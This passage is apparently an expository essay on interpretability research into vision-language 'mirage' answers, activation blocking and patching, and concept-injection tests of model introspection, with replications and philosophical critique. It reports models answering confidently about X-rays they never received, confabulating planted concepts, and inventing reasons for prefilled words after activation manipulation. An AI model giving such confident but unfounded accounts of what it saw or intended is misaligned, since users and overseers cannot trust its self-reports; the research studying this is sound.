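Nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the picture, so the researchers asked each question twice, once with the picture and once without. They labelled the answer given with the picture "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and "non-mirage-like" if the model responded without the picture that it was unsure or couldn't answer. They set aside cases where the model answered confidently both times but differently.

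The rule can mislabel a model that reads the picture properly but would have guessed the same answer without it. The label for an answer the model gives with the picture also depends heavily on what the model wrote without the picture.

To keep the labels from just reflecting the topic, Ben-Levi and colleagues had another model reword each question four times. For some pictures, one wording produced a mirage-like answer and another did not. They trained probes on these pairs, using the same kind of simple classifier that others have used to find letter counts inside models. The table gives results for questions about radiology images, where guessing would be right half the time.

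| What the classifier received | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the answer | 62% | 59% |
| Activations from the run with the picture | 75% | 72% |
| Those activations minus the ones from the run without the picture | 97% | 96% |

The two highest figures come from comparing runs with and without the picture, not two wordings of a question. Subtracting one run from the other removes much of what they share, such as the subject of the question, and leaves mostly what the picture changed. An ordinary probe has to find the same signal among everything else the model is processing.

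The probe may reach its high figures by detecting whether the model's two answers are alike, which anyone could find out by reading them. The researchers defined the labels by comparing the two answers, and the subtraction compares the activations behind them. If a model writes "I can't tell without the image" in one run and a diagnosis in the other, its activations should differ more than if it writes nearly the same sentence twice. The probe would also be awkward to use for catching mirages in practice, because it requires running the model again without the picture.

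The figures of 72 and 75 per cent are better evidence that something in the run with the picture distinguishes the two kinds of answer, because they are well above what a classifier could achieve from the words alone. The same kind of probe scored only 57 to 68 per cent on the harder university and medical questions. The researchers found no signal in the vision encoder or projector, which suggests that the difference arises in the language model.

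### False pictures and clues in the text

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that some mirages come from the text alone and others from a false picture inside the model. They suspect that results were better on radiology questions because mirages about radiology images mostly involve a false picture, while those in the other benchmarks are a mixture that is harder for a probe to separate.

As evidence, they had GPT-5-mini judge whether a person would need the picture to answer each question. Of the radiology questions that produced mirage-like answers, 98 per cent needed it, compared with 58 per cent of the university questions and 50 per cent of the medical ones. They also measured how much the text helps a model towards the correct answer a*:

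PHI(Q) = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

The result is positive when the question makes the correct answer more probable than a prompt with no information does. For Ovis, it averaged 1.20 on the university questions, 0.30 on the medical ones and −0.41 on the radiology ones. The text of a radiology question tended to make the right answer less probable, but the model still answered confidently. Within the radiology benchmark, mirage-like answers were more common when the text helped less.

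This fits the idea of a false picture but doesn't show that one exists. A model could also answer a short question about an X-ray by picking a common diagnosis, without representing anything like an image. Another of the researchers' results counts against their explanation. If a mixture of two kinds of mirage makes probes less accurate, training a probe only on questions that need the picture should help, but accuracy on the university and medical questions stayed around 60 per cent. The researchers reply that people and models may need pictures for different questions, which is plausible but makes the hypothesis harder to test.

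They acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the signal they found causes mirages. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its answers change too.

### Blocking and swapping

One way to do this is to stop the model from using the image data while leaving the image in its input. For each pair of tokens i and j, the attention mechanism calculates a score s and converts it into a weight, which determines how much i takes from j:

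weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

If a researcher sets the attention scores for the visual tokens to minus infinity, their attention weights become zero and the other weights grow so that the total is still one. She can do this in every layer or only some, and for the whole picture or only the patches that show the break. If the model still answers "broken radius" with all attention to the picture blocked, the picture wasn't necessary for that answer.

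The result depends on which routes the researcher blocks. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Yadav and colleagues applied this method to LLaVA models and found that information from the picture passes first to the tokens of the question, and from there to the position where the model produces its answer. Someone who blocked only the direct route from the picture to the answer could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the picture. Blocking can also make it look as if the model relied on the blocked information when it didn't, because blocking puts the model in a state that didn't occur in training, and the answer may change just because the model no longer works properly. Researchers should therefore also check what happens when they block patches that don't matter.

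Another method is to copy activations from one run into another. Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question about two X-rays in separate runs, one showing a broken radius and the other a broken scaphoid. She then copies the activations at one layer and position from the scaphoid run into the radius run. If the model now answers "scaphoid", the copied activations carry information that the answer depends on.

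Swapping activations could test for the false pictures that Ben-Levi and colleagues propose. A researcher could take activations from a run in which the model describes a broken bone in an X-ray it never received, and copy them into a run with no image and a neutral question, such as "What does the image show?" If those activations encode a false picture, the model should describe the same break. If they only make the model likely to say "radius", it might produce that word without consistent details.

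The best-known experiments on whether models can report their internal states use a related technique that adds something to the activations instead of swapping them.

### Planted thoughts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted concepts in several of Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed. According to Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), the company first published the work in October 2025. To find an activation pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Adding this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation makes the model more likely to talk about bread.

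Lindsey told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. He counted a trial as successful only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that had already mentioned the concept could infer from its own words that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the publicly released models tested raised a false alarm in 100 trials with nothing planted, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. A positive report was therefore fairly informative in this experiment, but a denial wasn't. If a model notices 20 per cent of planted thoughts and never raises a false alarm, and half the trials contain a planted thought, a denial only lowers the chance of one from 50 to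 44 per cent.

The wording of the question made a large difference. When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and just asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes 20 per cent of the time when no concept was planted and 42 per cent of the time when one was. Only two of the 50 answers in the second group suggested that the model had noticed the concept itself.

Another experiment bears more directly on whether models can tell what they received from what arose inside them. Lindsey showed each model a sentence and planted an unrelated word while the model processed it. He then asked the model either to say what word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence exactly. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but all the models did both tasks better than chance, so the planted word hadn't simply overwritten the sentence.

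But Lindsey asked for the thought and the text in separate prompts that specified which one he wanted. A student in the crash experiment could probably have described the film and repeated the question if asked for each separately. She had trouble deciding whether the broken glass came from the film or the question. A closer test would mention "bread" and ask the model whether the word had been in the sentence.

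Lindsey also tested whether models recognise their own words. Developers can write the start of a model's response for it, which is called prefilling. Lindsey prefilled the word "bread" where it didn't fit the conversation, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. When he also planted "bread" in the model's earlier activations, it was more likely to say the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Planting a random word, or planting "bread" only after the response, had much less effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on what it had computed before the word appeared, not just on whether the word fitted the conversation. This also means that someone with access to a model's activations can make it claim it intended a word it didn't choose.

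### Replications

The experiment has worked with several open models, though the results are less clear than the originals. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in two of the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 3.1 405B. The table gives each rate at the model's best layer for that measure, excluding garbled and off-topic answers.

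| Measure | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a planted thought | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. Wrong guesses were usually common, concrete things with pleasant associations, whatever the researchers had planted. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is unusual and then make up what it is. In another test, prefilling the concept word earlier in the conversation helped the models name the concept much more than it helped them notice something unusual, which supports the idea that noticing and naming are separate.

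Planting a concept also made Qwen more likely to answer yes to absurd questions. With one of the settings that worked well, it said 29 per cent of the time that it detected a feeling of having hands. It answered yes less often to these questions than when asked about its own planted thoughts, so this bias doesn't explain the whole effect. When the concept was planted at many other layers, though, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had a planted thought as to say that it had one itself.

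Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a smaller Qwen model reported planted concepts only 0.3 per cent of the time by default, but 39.9 per cent of the time after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The concepts the model named also carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had planted. This seems to conflict with the idea that models make up the content, but Lederman and Mahowald point out that planting a concept makes a model more likely to say the word for it, whether or not the model has recognised anything.

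Anthropic's follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), isn't an independent replication, because Lindsey advised it. According to Macar, one of its lead authors, open models again raised no false alarms, and the ability was absent until developers trained the models to act as assistants. The paper's grading instructions reject answers that seem to describe a physical object. If the planted word is "bread", for example, "Yes, I detect a bread" doesn't count, because the model may be claiming to perceive bread rather than to have a thought about it.

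In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) came closer to a real test of source monitoring. They point out that in Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are always true together, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd. So they added trials where they left the activations alone and instead put a sentence like "You are obsessed with bread" in the prompt.

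When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could report only an injected thought or nothing, they reproduced Lindsey's result but often called the written instruction an injected thought. That could be reasonable, since neither answer describes a manipulative prompt. But when the researchers added an option for manipulative prompts, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Even with the instruction in their context windows, these models couldn't tell it apart from a change to their activations.

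Singh and colleagues could test only open models, so their result may not apply to Claude. They think developers could probably train models to tell the two cases apart, but doubt that this alone would amount to introspection.

### Whether this is introspection

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that language models don't introspect, even if they can report some of their internal states correctly. She doesn't discuss Lindsey's experiments. Her main example is a test by Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, who asked a model to estimate its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks the next token. The model judged whether the setting was high or low from the style of a text it had written. Zakharova compares this to someone who rereads her own paragraph about elephants and concludes from its muddled style that she must have been anxious. That person could have judged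 a stranger's paragraph the same way.

People can be wrong about what they feel, but when they introspect, they don't seem able to be wrong about who feels it. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker explained it with the example that nobody who feels hungry wonders, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" The model in the temperature test has no such immunity, because it relies on text that any system could have written.

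Lindsey answers this well by requiring that a model's report not depend on what it has already written. He counts a detection only if it comes before the model mentions the concept, when a reader of the conversation would have no evidence of the planted thought. This shows that the information comes from inside the model, but not that the model represents the state as its own. Qwen will report that another model had a planted thought, which gives some reason to doubt that it does.

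Zakharova also argues that introspection takes time and so needs a subject that persists, but that only a written record connects one step of a chat to the next. She anticipates the reply that a subject might exist for just a single pass through the network. Lindsey can also reply that he never claimed to have found a subject. He describes his finding as a "functional" kind of introspective awareness and leaves open whether models have anything like human self-awareness.

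Her remaining argument is harder to answer. A smart heating system monitors its own thermostats, adjusts them and sends reports to its owner's phone, but nobody thinks it introspects. Lindsey tries to exclude such cases by requiring the model to represent its own state, for instance as "a thought about bread", before reporting it. But he acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence of this. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could report many planted thoughts by following a simple rule, which is to write "my activations were altered" whenever its activations are unusually large. A model that followed this rule would monitor itself only as the heating system does.

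To settle this, the experimenters would have to show that the model uses its representation for more than producing the report. They could check, for example, whether a model that notices a planted thought about bread also becomes more cautious about its other answers, and whether that caution goes away when they remove the representation. They can at least look for this directly, since they have access to all of the model's activations.

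But a model can make a warranted observation report without introspecting. Introspection, as Singh and colleagues define it, requires information that isn't available from the input alone. Whether a picture arrived is a fact about the input, so a model that checks for visual tokens and correctly reports that there are none has done all that the woman with the broken wrist needs. Tracking sources doesn't require a self either, since a heating system can record which sensor each reading came from.

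When a model reports an observation, there can still be a question about whether that same model made it. Suppose software shortens a conversation to "The user shared an X-ray, and the assistant examined it", and a different model takes over. The new model can work out that someone examined the X-ray, but it would be wrong to write "I saw the break earlier".
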